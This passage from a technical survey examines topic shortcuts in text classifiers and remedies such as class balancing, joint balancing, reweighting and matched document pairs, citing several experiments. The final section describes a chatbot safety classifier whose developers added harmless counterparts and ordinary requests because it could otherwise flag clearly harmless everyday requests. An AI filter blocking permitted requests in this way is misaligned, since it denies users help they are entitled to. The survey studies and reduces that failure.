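- Removing the topic from the training data also removes the link, much as Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko did with Wikipedia-specific comments, but the classifier will then meet the topic for the first time in use.

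A developer who removes a topic can check the result with a topic-disjoint test, which *Topic Bias in Emotion Classification* (2023) applies to each topic in turn. The test is less informative when a topic has no documents in one of the classes. If all of the developer's documents about gardening are negative, the test can measure how many of them the classifier wrongly labels positive, but not whether the classifier would recognize a positive one.

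### Class balancing compared with joint balancing

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compares the two kinds of balancing most directly. It uses two text collections, Civil Comments and MultiNLI, and two photo collections. The attributes are again identity mentions in Civil Comments and negation words in MultiNLI. Both are narrower than topic, because a few words are enough to reveal them.

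They trained BERT with each method, tried 50 random combinations of settings, and ran each combination five times. They chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data with attribute labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test data, with the standard deviation over the runs.

| Training data | Civil Comments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 61.3% ± 2.0 | 67.6% ± 1.2 |
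| Classes balanced, by downsampling | 51.2% ± 3.0 | 64.9% ± 1.4 |
| Classes balanced, by sampling probability | 67.5% ± 0.6 | 68.0% ± 1.9 |
| Cells balanced, by downsampling | 71.8% ± 1.4 | 68.9% ± 0.8 |
| Cells balanced, by sampling probability | 72.0% ± 1.9 | 69.6% ± 1.0 |

On Civil Comments, downsampling to balance the cells scored 20 points higher than downsampling to balance the classes. Lost data can't explain this gap, because balancing the cells left fewer comments (about 51,000 of the 269,000) than balancing the classes did (61,000). But the 20 points overstate the benefit of breaking the link between identity and toxicity. Balancing the classes by sampling probability leaves that link as strong as downsampling them does, yet it reached 67.5%, only 4.5 points below balancing the cells.

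Even this gain may depend on how carefully the researchers trained the alternative. LaBonte and colleagues later reached 77.6% on Civil Comments with their mixture of downsampling and oversampling, which balances only the classes. The two studies used different training procedures, so their figures aren't strictly comparable.

MultiNLI's classes are already equal in size, so class balancing left the data almost unchanged. Balancing the cells raised worst-group accuracy by only one or two points, even though negation is strongly linked to contradiction. Downsampling all six cells to the size of the smallest, which had 1,521 sentence pairs, had reduced the data from about 206,000 pairs to about 9,000.

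Idrissi and colleagues think balancing was too drastic for this collection. Only 7% of the pairs contain one of the negation words, so a classifier has to learn to use other evidence anyway, and losing data may cancel out the benefit of removing the link. A more flexible method, which gives extra weight during training to whichever cell has the highest loss, reached 78.0%.

The independence weights might also suit such a collection better, although Idrissi and colleagues did not test them. Giving every cell the same total weight raises the share of pairs with negation from 7% to 50% and gives each pair in the smallest cell a weight of about 23. The independence weights keep the share at 7% and give those same pairs a weight of about 3.

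### Choosing between downsampling and weighting

Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying downsampling first. Downsampling the cells and reweighting them gave almost the same worst-group accuracy, averaged over their four collections (78.8% and 78.4%), but a pass through the training data took 5 minutes with downsampling and 33 with reweighting. Downsampling was also less sensitive to the training settings. Without early stopping and strong weight decay (a penalty on large model weights), worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points with downsampling and 12 points with reweighting.

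The theory of simple linear classifiers suggests why. If a straight boundary can separate the training classes perfectly, long training without such a penalty moves the boundary to where the margin between the classes is widest. That position depends only on the documents closest to it, so reweighting the documents doesn't change it, but downsampling can by removing some of the closest ones. The proof doesn't cover large neural networks, but experiments with them followed the same pattern.

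Stopping early makes reweighting behave more like downsampling. Suppose a training procedure draws 10,000 documents from the corpus of politics and sport, with equal probability for each cell. About 2,500 draws will come from the 7,200 negative sport documents. Some documents will come up more than once, so the model will train on only about 2,100 of them. It will train on each positive sport document 12 or 13 times on average.

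Attribute labels mattered even more for choosing a model than for training one. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group validation accuracy, the worst-group result fell by 10 points with downsampled cells and 17 points with reweighted cells. Someone with only a few hundred reliable topic labels should therefore put them in the validation data first.

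### Evidence from topics and concepts

Several experiments come closer to testing reliance on topic. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark in which they could set the strength of a shortcut. In the part most relevant to topic, a classifier had to predict a reviewer's four-level rating of a beer's palate (how it feels in the mouth). They attached a passage about either aroma or appearance to each palate review, choosing it without regard to the opinion it expressed. The passage's subject was therefore irrelevant to the correct rating.

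In the training data, passages with higher palate ratings were more likely to be about aroma, and a parameter, λ, controlled the strength of this relation. One test set had the same relation at full strength, and another reversed it. The table gives BERT's average accuracy over five runs.

| λ in training | Aroma passages, from lowest to highest rating | Same relation | Reversed relation | Gap (points) |
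|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0%, 33%, 67%, 100% | 78.8% | 66.4% | 12.4 |
| 0.8 | 0%, 27%, 53%, 80% | 78.5% | 73.0% | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% | 78.9% | 76.3% | 2.6 |

The gap shrank as the subject became more evenly spread over the ratings, and accuracy on the matching test hardly changed. Between λ = 1.0 and λ = 0.6, the gap fell by nearly 80%, while the mutual information between subject and rating fell by only about 60%, assuming the four ratings were equally common. Partial balancing may therefore achieve most of the benefit, which would be useful where full balancing would mean losing too much data.

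However, the benchmark never reached full balance. Even at λ = 0.6, no review with the lowest rating had an aroma passage. The passages were also separate pieces of text, and a model can probably learn to ignore them more easily than a subject that runs through a whole document.

The same pattern appeared with single words. Zhou, Tang and colleagues used reviews of restaurants and other businesses, with exactly the same number in each class, and inserted "honestly" more often into reviews with higher ratings. When they reversed this relation in the test set, BERT's accuracy fell by 27.0 points at λ = 1.0 and by 2.8 points at λ = 0.6.

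Larger models were much less affected by the subject of the added passage. Three Llama models from 2023 and 2024 lost 1 to 2 points of macro F1 at full strength, while BERT lost 13. But size alone did not prevent large losses on every cue, since one of the three, Llama3-8b, lost 23 points when the cue was the reviewer's opinion of the aroma.

#### Adding generated texts

Zhou and colleagues, who gave the "Thai steak" example, balanced real review collections. They used ChatGPT to mark whether each text mentioned a concept, such as food, price or music. For one concept, 90.4% of ChatGPT's labels matched human labels.

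To measure reliance on a concept, they compared accuracy on texts with and without it, separately for each label. With two labels, their measure is the difference in accuracy among positives minus the difference among negatives. It is zero when the concept has the same effect on accuracy in both classes. The politics-and-sport classifier described earlier was 27 points more accurate on politics among positives and 33 points less accurate among negatives, so its measure would be 27 − (−33) = 60.

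They then balanced the labels among texts with the concept, in some cases by downsampling. In others, they took texts that had the scarce label but lacked the concept, and asked ChatGPT to add the concept without changing the sentiment. For instance, ChatGPT added a sentence about a small café with limited choices to a complaint about a zoo, which gave the collection another negative text about food. For comparison, they masked the ten words most strongly associated with each concept.

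For DistilBERT, the average size of the measure across eight concepts in three collections was 4.9 points on the original data, about 4.4 with masking, 3.4 after downsampling and 2.7 with the generated texts. The generated texts also raised average accuracy on texts with the concept from 79.2% to 80.4% on a test subset with balanced labels.

Results varied widely around these averages. For music in film reviews, the measure fell from 12.1 to 7.7 with downsampling and to 4.1 with generated texts. For style in shoe reviews, it fell from 11.6 to only 9.8 with downsampling and 9.2 with generated texts. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions with about 2,400 training examples, downsampling changed a 5.2-point bias towards "yes" in texts about history into a 9.0-point bias towards "no".

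With the larger Llama 2 model, both kinds of balancing increased the bias for music, from 5.4 points to 8.6 and 8.0. Averaged over the ten concepts tested on reviews with this model, masking worked about as well as adding generated texts. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between repeated training runs, so some of these differences may be noise.

Part of the remaining bias may also come from their definition of balance. They describe evening out the labels among texts that contain the concept, which doesn't guarantee the same label proportions among texts that lack it. If half the reviews that mention food are positive but only a third of the others are, food still predicts a positive label. A developer who adds texts to one combination of concept and label should therefore recalculate the odds ratio over all four combinations.

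#### Sampling by topic for stance detection

Stance detection means identifying an author's attitude to a given subject, such as gun control. Some subjects attract mostly one attitude in the available data, so a classifier can guess the stance from the subject. Arakelyan, Arora and Augenstein (2023), in *Topic-Guided Sampling For Data-Efficient Multi-Domain Stance Detection*, tried to reduce such imbalances in a benchmark of 16 data sets by selecting less than 10% of the texts:

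1. A topic model groups the texts into clusters.
2. Each cluster receives a share of the sample in proportion to its size, with at least one text.
3. Within a cluster, the procedure computes the average embedding and picks the text least similar to it.
4. It updates the average to take account of the chosen text and repeats the search until the cluster's share is full.

For the 20 most common subjects, the standard deviation of the label counts fell on average from 591 to 11.7. Taking a one-tenth sample with the same label proportions would reduce it to about 59, so the improvement in balance is roughly fivefold. Arakelyan and colleagues call the procedure stratified, but the algorithm they print doesn't use the stance labels, so it is unclear how the procedure achieves this improvement.

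A classifier trained on the topic-guided sample reached an average F1 of 69.1 on the benchmark, compared with 61.1 for random samples of the same size and 64.0 for stratified random samples. With one whole data set held out at a time, F1 was 59.4 for the topic-guided sample and 50.4 for a stratified one.

These results also depend partly on a training objective that pulls together the representations of texts with the same label. With ordinary training, the advantage over stratified sampling on the full benchmark fell from 5.1 points to 2.4. The sampling procedure also selects unusually varied texts, which could improve F1 even if the labels stayed skewed. Arakelyan and colleagues did not test whether the classifier still predicted stance from topic, so the experiment is better evidence that topic-guided sampling reduces the amount of training data needed than that it stops classifiers from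 relying on topic.

### Checking the result

After balancing, a topic-only baseline trained with the new weights or on the new sample should do no better than chance on held-out documents balanced in the same way. This check of the training data comes first, and is worth repeating with finer topics and with topic labels from another source, because data balanced on faulty labels will always look balanced according to those labels.

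The check matters more when documents mix several topics, because each document then belongs to several overlapping cells and a weight that corrects one topic can disturb another. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) describes this problem for words. The study reweighted the sentence pairs in SNLI to even out the labels for 3,866 lexical features at once. For each feature, it measured the average absolute difference between the label shares in examples with the feature and those in the whole training set. This difference shrank or stayed about the same for most of the 137 features examined, but grew for two. Calculating the same measure for each topic shows where the weights have failed.

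The next step is to compare the classifier's accuracy on aligned and conflicting documents, as defined by the original training data. A useful control is a second classifier trained on a random class-balanced sample of the same size. In the example, that would be 400 positives and 400 negatives, drawn without balancing topics. Without this control, it would be hard to tell the effect of balancing topics from the effect of training on only 800 documents.

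The test documents should be a random sample from the setting where the classifier will run. If the developer balances the test set like the training set, the overall accuracy and precision describe a mixture of documents that may never occur in practice. If a random sample contains too few conflicting documents for a reliable estimate, the developer can label more of them, drawn at random from the same setting. This doesn't affect accuracy within each cell, but the developer then has to weight the cells by their shares in real use when calculating the overall figure.

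Training on equal cells also makes the model score documents as if both classes were equally common. If 10% of the documents it is used on are positive, whatever their topic, dividing the predicted odds of being positive by nine corrects this, as it does after class balancing. If the proportion of positives differs between topics, no single correction will work. In the original corpus, the two documents with equally strong wording had a 57% and an 8% chance of being positive, but the jointly balanced classifier would give both the same score. If overall accuracy falls on a realistic test set while the gap between aligned and conflicting documents shrinks, balancing may therefore have removed a relation between topic and class that was worth keeping.

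## Why topic reliance can survive a topic-balanced training set

After joint balancing, the topics on the developer's list no longer predict the label. However, the classifier learns from the text rather than the list, and the text also contains narrower subjects, combinations of subjects and rare names, any of which may still predict the label. Topic can also change what a word means, and then no choice of weights will separate topic from legitimate evidence. The support for these explanations varies, and most of it comes from experiments on single words, names or images.

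### Topics that are too broad

Joint downsampling leaves 200 documents in each cell of the politics-and-sport corpus. Suppose every positive sport document is about football and every negative one is about tennis, while the politics documents have no such division.

| | Positive | Negative | Correct if the rule picks the best label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 200 | 200 | 200 of 400 |
| Football | 200 | 0 | 200 of 200 |
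| Tennis | 0 | 200 | 200 of 200 |

A rule based on these three subjects gets 600 of the 800 documents right, or 75%. A baseline that uses only the topics "politics" and "sport" scores 50%, so the developer would wrongly conclude that topic no longer predicts the label.

Balancing the broad topics still helped. On the class-balanced sample of 2,000 documents, a rule based on the same three subjects would have been right 90% of the time, because politics also predicted the label there. Balancing the topics lowered the mutual information between the finer topics and the label from 0.64 bits to 0.50, but this is still more than the 0.28 bits that the developer would have measured between the broad topics and the label before balancing.

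Comparing accuracy across the four cells won't reveal the problem, because held-out documents from the same corpus follow the same pattern and the football rule raises accuracy in both sport cells. Reweighting the documents can't fix it either, because the corpus has no negative documents about football, so the developer has to find some. Most corpora would be less extreme. If football made up 80% of the positive sport documents and 20% of the negative ones, the rule would score 65%.

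The arithmetic holds without an experiment, but it doesn't show how often such divisions occur or whether classifiers use them. The divisions do occur, for example in Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko's corpus, where toxicity varies across the Wikipedia-specific topics.

The closest controlled test of whether a model uses a hidden division used images. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) trained networks to tell small handwritten digits from large ones. Each image included a strip of red or blue noise whose color was linked to the label. After joint balancing of color and label, the network was 88.0% accurate on images where color and label were unrelated, and 83.6% accurate in its worst group.

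They then added a green cross in the left or right corner, which was linked to both the label and the color, and again balanced only the color. This time accuracy was 76.9% on images like the training set but 64.7% on images where neither cue predicted the label. Worst-group accuracy was 55.5%. The cross corresponds to the unlisted subtopic, although it is a separate cue rather than a subdivision of the color.

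The result was less clear for photographs of celebrities. Balancing blond hair against gender raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, still far below the overall accuracy of 83.9%. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that another attribute caused the remaining gap, but they didn't identify one.

### Links in combinations of words

In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith tested whether a model stops relying on single words once those words are more weakly linked to the label. They chose three tasks about pairs of texts, in which one word alone should reveal nothing about the label: deciding how two sentences relate (SNLI), whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI), and whether two questions from Quora are duplicates (QQP).

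They looked for a weight for each training example that would make every common word neutral. For each word and each label, the goal was

(weight of examples with the word and the label) / (weight of all examples with the word) = 1 / (number of labels).

Because the words overlap, usually no set of weights satisfies every equation, so the procedure minimizes the sum of the squared differences between each equation's two sides. Training then multiplies each example's loss by that example's weight. On a fourth data set, MultiNLI, the average gap for single words rose from 2.2 to 8.4 percentage points, so Serrano and colleagues continued with only the other three.

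The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the label shares among examples that contain a feature and the overall label shares. The word-pair figures come from 200 randomly chosen pairs per data set.

| Data set | Single words, original | Single words, reweighted | Word pairs, original | Word pairs, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 5.7 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 12.2 |
| QNLI | 4.2 | 1.2 | 13.4 | 17.3 |
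| QQP | 15.4 | 4.7 | 21.5 | 22.4 |

Reweighting made single words less predictive and word pairs more predictive. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* gives a small example of how pairs can predict a label when single words don't. Its four training texts are "very good" and "not bad", labeled positive, and "very bad" and "not good", labeled negative. Each word occurs once with each label, but each pair occurs with only one label.

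#### The permutation test

Serrano and colleagues tested whether the trained models relied on the words by comparing accuracy on two sets of test examples. For a given word, the usual set holds the examples whose label was most strongly linked to that word in training, and the unusual set holds the rest. These correspond to aligned and conflicting documents, with a word in place of a topic. If the model doesn't rely on the word, its accuracy should be the same on both sets.

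A permutation test measures how surprising a difference in accuracy would be if the model were equally likely to be right on usual and unusual examples. It keeps the total number of correct answers fixed and considers every way of distributing them over the examples. The p-value is the proportion of these arrangements in which the usual set has at least as many correct answers as it actually did. Suppose each set has 10 examples, and the model is right on all 10 usual ones and 6 unusual ones. There are 4,845 ways to place 16 correct answers among 20 examples, and 210 of them put 10 in the usual set, so the p-value is 210/4,845, or 4.3%.

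They applied one test to the 50 words most strongly linked to each label, leaving out very common words such as "the". An example can belong to both sets if it contains words with different usual labels. The table shows p-values for RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, over three training runs, and for single runs of an LSTM, an older type of network that they trained from scratch.

| Model and data set | Original data | Reweighted data |
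|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ to 2 × 10⁻²³ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| RoBERTa, QNLI | 0.006 to 0.053 | 0.26 to 0.76 |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LSTM, SNLI | 6 × 10⁻⁸³ | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |
| LSTM, QNLI | 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| LSTM, QQP | about 10⁻⁶³⁸ | about 10⁻⁷⁶² |

On SNLI and QQP, RoBERTa still did significantly better on the usual sets after reweighting. Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because the LSTMs showed the same pattern without it. According to the paper, reweighting raised the LSTMs' p-values, but on QQP it lowered the p-value.

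These results are weaker evidence against balancing than they look. The gap for single words on SNLI fell by only 30%, so the model may have learned the remaining gap. With enough test examples, even a small difference in accuracy can produce a tiny p-value. Mislabeled examples may also account for some of that difference, since they are more concentrated in the unusual set.

Serrano and colleagues suggest that the models learned the bias from the word pairs, but they didn't test this directly. The explanation also doesn't fit the QNLI results well. Reweighting made QNLI's word pairs more predictive, but RoBERTa showed no significant bias on QNLI afterwards.

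They also suggest that the unusual examples are too few and too similar. In SNLI, 2,368 training examples with the word "nobody" are contradictions and 13 are not. Balancing that word alone would require weighting each of the 13 about 364 times as heavily as a contradiction. The model would still train on only 13 distinct examples of "nobody" without a contradiction, and some of those might be mislabeled.

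Applying these results to topic is an inference. The word-pair result suggests that a classifier could still rely on topic when documents mix two topics. For example, health and politics might each be balanced across labels while most documents about health policy have the same label. But a developer who assigns each document one topic can balance the topics exactly if every topic has documents with every label, which avoids the incomplete balancing of SNLI's 3,866 overlapping words.

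### Cues that appear in very few documents

A cue can be too rare to affect a topic-only baseline and still change the classifier's answers. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) tested this with film reviews and the language model GPT-2. They shortened each review to two sentences and replaced the actor's name in a few of the 24,862 training reviews. One actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones.

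The training, validation and test sets all had equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so class balancing did not prevent this result. However, the actors' names were not balanced against the labels, so the experiment doesn't test joint balancing.

The next table shows the effect of putting the "positive" actor into negative test reviews. It averages the results of four models, each trained with a different pair of actors. The review counts are approximate.

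| Training reviews with the name | Accuracy, original actor | Accuracy, "positive" actor | Loss in each model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (2) | 75.5% | 74.8% | −2 to 6 |
| 0.03% (7) | 74.9% | 73.2% | −1 to 7 |
| 0.1% (25) | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0 to 16 |
| 0.3% (75) | 69.9% | 33.4% | 24 to 51 |
| 1% (250) | 76.8% | 3.6% | 68 to 82 |

At 0.3%, putting the "negative" actor into positive reviews also lowered accuracy, from 84.1% to 54.3%. If each name occurs in 0.3% of the reviews, together they occur in 0.6%, so a baseline that uses only these names would be right about 50.3% of the time. Held-out accuracy would also barely change, however the model used the names. A developer could therefore easily overlook a cue that reverses many of the model's answers when it appears with the other label.

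The effect at 0.1% is much less certain, because two of the four models barely changed while the other two lost about 15 points. Eshuijs and colleagues also varied how often the name appeared with its usual label at this frequency. When 80% of the reviews with the name had the usual label, accuracy on the misleading reviews still fell by an average of 4 points. Given the differences between models, that average is weak evidence that a mostly balanced rare cue lowers accuracy.

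Replacing internal activations showed that much of the effect came from a few attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information from one word to another. These heads responded to the actor's name and pushed the output directly towards a label. Switching them off reduced the average loss on misleading reviews, across both classes, from about 30 points to 6.

A name is much easier for a model to detect than a topic, which may use different words in every document. GPT-2 is also a 2019 model, and its accuracy of about 77% on unaltered reviews suggests that two sentences of a review often contain little other evidence. The experiment therefore does not establish 0.3% as a threshold for topics, but it does give a reason to search for rare subjects and names that occur in only one class, even when they are too rare to justify a separate cell.

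Downsampling makes such coincidences more likely. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) gives the probability that a feature unrelated to the class has the same value in all *n* positive examples, which is 2^(1−*n*) if the feature is present half the time. By the same arithmetic, if a rare name occurs in eight documents of a balanced set of 800, the probability that all eight have the same label is about 1 in 128. Among 10,000 such names and phrases, roughly 80 would predict the label perfectly by chance. A model would probably not learn them from eight documents, since seven reviews had little effect on most of the GPT-2 models.

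### When balancing removes the dependence on topic

Schrouff and colleagues derive conditions under which joint balancing works, using causal graphs, in which an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. A genre classifier could have this graph:

- collection method → genre → style of the text
- collection method → topic → topical words

Genre and topic go together only because of how someone collected the corpus. A writer who sets out to produce a review or a news report chooses the style to suit the genre, and the topic determines the topical words. In this case, the probability of a genre given the text is proportional to

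P(genre) × P(style | genre) × Σ P(topical words | topic) × P(topic | genre),

where the sum runs over the topics. Joint balancing replaces P(topic | genre) with P(topic). The sum then has the same value for every genre and cancels out, so the best possible classifier uses only style. In the digit experiment with color as the only extra cue, which has this kind of graph, balancing worked well.

The error rate of the best classifier doesn't depend on how often each topic appears in each genre in later data if two conditions hold. First, once the topic is known, the topical words contain no further information about the genre or its style. Second, once the genre is known, the style contains no information about the topic. This result assumes that genres remain equally common and that the way people write about each topic in each genre doesn't change. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary,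 and a real classifier may not find the best solution.

The football corpus breaks the first condition because, even after the topic "sport" is known, the word "football" still predicts the label.

#### Words that depend on both topic and label

Topic and label can also affect the same words, as in this graph:

threat → "attack" ← sport

Suppose the positive documents in the jointly balanced corpus are threats, and the word "attack" occurs in every sport document, where it may describe play, and in every threatening politics document, but nowhere else. "Attack" then occurs in 600 documents, of which 400 are threats. A classifier with no other evidence should therefore give each of the 600 a 67% probability of being a threat.

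The classifier would label all the harmless sport documents as threats, so its worst-group accuracy would be zero. Its average predicted probability of a threat would be 67% for sport and 33% for politics, although threats are equally common in both. The topic-only baseline would still score 50%. Better evidence elsewhere in the text would reduce the problem, but balancing doesn't supply that evidence.

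Schrouff and colleagues built an image version of this, in which the color of the noise depended on both the label and a second factor. After joint balancing, accuracy was 90.3% on images like the training set. On test images that no longer mixed the two signals, accuracy fell to 67.2% and worst-group accuracy was zero. This test was harsher than a change of topic proportions alone, because it changed how the color was produced as well as how often the cues occurred together.

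In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) draw a related distinction between a feature's necessity and its sufficiency for a label. The probability of necessity is the probability that the label would change if the feature did, and the probability of sufficiency is the probability that adding the feature would produce the label. Replacing "Titanic" with another film title rarely changes the sentiment of a review, so the title is neither necessary nor sufficient. Removing "not" often changes the meaning, so "not" can be necessary even though it isn't sufficient.

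They report that balancing works for irrelevant features but doesn't make performance equal across the values of necessary ones. Their irrelevant feature was "!!", which they inserted into sentence pairs, mostly those with one label. Their necessary features were negation and words shared by both sentences.

Whether topic is useful to a classifier depends on the task. The subject of a review usually has no bearing on whether the review is favourable, but a threat detector that ignored topic would do worse, because it needs context to classify "shoot" as harmless in advice about photography.

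For necessary features, a remaining difference in accuracy is also hard to interpret. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa on pairs of sentences that shared most of their words, but where the second sentence didn't follow from the first. It got 93.6% of the MultiNLI pairs right but only 56.2% of those from HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on shared words. HANS also requires grammatical knowledge that MultiNLI rarely tests, so the shortcut may not be the only cause of the lower score. Conflicting documents in a topic test can likewise be harder for reasons other than a topic shortcut.

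### When balancing creates a new dependence

In some tasks, people's reactions to a text produce its label. Joint balancing can then link topic to the evidence the classifier should use.

Suppose a website has equal numbers of book and film reviews, half of each well written, and records whether readers found each review helpful. The site happens to show film reviews to more generous readers. Readers rate 60% of well-written book reviews and 20% of poor ones helpful, compared with 90% and 70% for film reviews. Overall, 40% of book reviews and 80% of film reviews are rated helpful.

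The independence weights make 60% of each topic helpful, as in the corpus overall, by giving more weight to helpful book reviews and unhelpful film reviews. After weighting, 58% of the book reviews are well written, compared with 44% of the film reviews. The weights therefore remove the correlation between topic and label but create one between topic and writing quality.

Schrouff and colleagues tested this kind of task by having models predict whether readers had found Amazon reviews helpful. The extra factor was an artificial suffix added to common words such as "the", so the result concerns an obvious marker rather than topic. The table compares a BERT model trained on class-balanced data with one trained on jointly balanced data.

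| Training data | Accuracy on data like the training set | Accuracy with suffix and label unrelated | Worst-group accuracy with suffix and label unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced | 65.8% | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| Jointly balanced | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% |

Class balancing left the model heavily dependent on the suffix. Joint balancing removed much of that dependence, but the worst group still scored below chance. The paper describes the fall from 65.8% to 57.4% as a large loss in performance. But the two figures come from different test distributions, and the class-balanced model could use the suffix to score well on its own test distribution. When the suffix was unrelated to the label, the jointly balanced model was slightly more accurate.

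The new link between topic and evidence can matter more when a developer adds another remedy. In the same review task, a training penalty that discourages predictions from varying with the suffix worked better on the original data than on the jointly balanced data, where it also removed some legitimate evidence.

### Balancing everything and balancing one topic variable

Schwartz and Stanovsky, in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing can't remove all shortcuts without also removing what a model should learn. They start from Gardner and colleagues' claim that no single word should predict the label. If a word can mislead a model because context changes its meaning, so can a phrase. A model that has memorized "very good" as positive will misread "not very good". Balancing single words is therefore not enough, and the same argument applies to phrases of any length.

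Balancing every combination of features removes the information a classifier needs to learn the task. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two features is present, and 0 otherwise. Each feature alone occurs equally often with both labels, but the two together determine the label. Balancing the pairs as well would make every input appear equally often with both labels, leaving nothing to learn. In general, if the longest document has *n* words, balancing all combinations of up to *n* words also balances each complete document. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing removes every shortcut while keeping enough information.

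They also doubt that such a point would be desirable. Readers fill gaps in a text with defaults, such as assuming that people are happy to receive a gift. A model trained on data that balanced away every default would have none to use when the context is missing.

Much of this argument doesn't apply to balancing one known topic variable. If politics and sport are split evenly between two labels, a classifier can still learn from all the differences in wording within each topic. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some shortcuts and can improve generalization. They also make an exception for social biases, where a developer may want the model to have no default at all. An example would be a detector that treats posts about Islam as probable abuse.

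The football example shows that balancing by topic can still be insufficient. Dividing the topics more finely helps up to a point, but 200 subtopics and two classes make 400 combinations of subtopic and class. In a corpus of 10,000 documents, these would average 25 documents each, and many would have far fewer or none. Balancing topic jointly with individual words would come closer to the destructive case. For the threat detector, it could remove the difference between "shoot" in a quarrel and "shoot" in photography advice.

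Whether a classifier should default to topic depends on how it will be used. If topic predicts the label in that use, it can help with short or ambiguous documents, and balancing discards that help. If the link between topic and label came from the search terms or the choice of sources, the default is wrong.

### Uneven training sets that do as well or better

Equal cells aren't always necessary for high accuracy. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, studied a mathematical model in which one group of features depends on the label and another on an attribute such as topic. They calculated a linear classifier's accuracy on a balanced test after training on each of 117,649 mixtures of the four label-attribute cells. Equal cells gave an accuracy of 92.1%, and a tenth of the mixtures gave at least 91.8%.

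Some of these mixtures are uneven but contain no link between topic and class. For example, if the classes are equal in size and 90% of the documents in each are about politics, topic doesn't predict the label, and in this model the classifier does exactly as well as with equal cells. The calculation leaves out the errors caused by having few documents in a cell, which matter in practice. Pan and colleagues also found uneven mixtures that matched full balance in experiments with images and text.

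Chou and Hoang (2026) claim in *When Data Imbalance Helps* that a strong shortcut in the training data can help a model learn the correct rule. They use "imbalance" to mean the proportion of training examples in which the shortcut gives the right answer, not unequal class sizes.

They trained very small transformers, the type of network used in BERT and GPT-2, on sequences of five whole numbers between 0 and 19. The model had to classify the sum as odd or even, and the shortcut was to check whether the largest number was odd or even. The researchers counted a run as successful if the model correctly classified, in at least one check during training, all 2,048 test sequences for which the shortcut gave the wrong answer. The table shows the proportion of 30 runs that succeeded.

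| Training sequences where the shortcut is right | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang think the larger model learned the shortcut first, after which the 90% of examples that fit it produced almost no error. The remaining 10% then dominated training, with about 17 times as much influence on the model's adjustments as the others by the end, and the second layer may have had room to learn the sum. The smaller model kept relying on the shortcut. Chou and Hoang call this evidence correlational.

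The effect also depended on the task. With numbers between 0 and 10, the larger model succeeded in all ten runs even at 50%. Success was also sometimes temporary. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs at 90% reached a perfect score at some point, but only 6 kept it.

The models that failed at 50% had not learned to add the numbers and check the result. Chou and Hoang found no strong use of the largest number in those models, so the failures don't show that a shortcut can survive balancing. Pretrained text classifiers start with a lot of knowledge about language and are less likely to have that difficulty. The experiment included neither text nor topics, so it gives no reason to strengthen a topic link deliberately.

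## Matched examples and training methods that discourage use of topic

When balancing the existing documents isn't enough, a developer can write new ones, change the training procedure so that the model relies less on topic, or choose a different kind of model. A good remedy raises accuracy on conflicting documents without lowering it much on ordinary ones. The published experiments on topic measure accuracy on conflicting documents only indirectly.

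### Writing pairs on the same topic

The most direct remedy is to write a negative document for each positive one, on the same topic and in similar words. A rule based only on topic gives both documents the same label, so it gets one of them right and scores 50%. Unlike joint balancing, this also works for topics that nobody has listed. In the earlier football and tennis example, it would mean writing a negative football document for each positive one and a positive tennis document for each negative one.

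Pairs are useful for testing too. If a pair counts as correct only when the classifier labels both texts correctly, a topic-only rule scores zero and coin-flipping scores 25%.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes a classifier trained partly on such pairs. It labels requests to a chatbot as safe or unsafe before the chatbot receives them. The developers divided their safety policy into 2,940 narrow subcategories and required a harmless counterpart for every harmful one. The counterpart of a request about using accelerants for arson, for instance, could be a question about how forensic scientists detect them. The counterparts had to follow these rules:

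- The topic stays the same.
- The alarming vocabulary stays too, where possible.
- The purpose changes from misuse to one of nine legitimate interests: legal, historical, scientific, statistical, journalistic, policy, clinical or forensic, detection or enforcement, and etymological.
- The subject matter comes from four to six real statutes, cases, agencies, data sets or incidents. A search-based check corrected errors in about 3% of these references.
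- The harmless text contains no usable instructions for causing harm.

A language model wrote both halves of each pair in one step, imitating the length and tone of a real prompt. The developers put each pair, with all its translations and variants, entirely in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, a topic the classifier memorized from one half could have distorted its score on the other.

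They also found that a classifier needs ordinary harmless texts as well as close counterparts. Without the ordinary texts, it may flag everyday requests that are clearly harmless. About 17% of the final data is therefore general requests about subjects such as cooking, programming and schoolwork.

#### How well the pairs work

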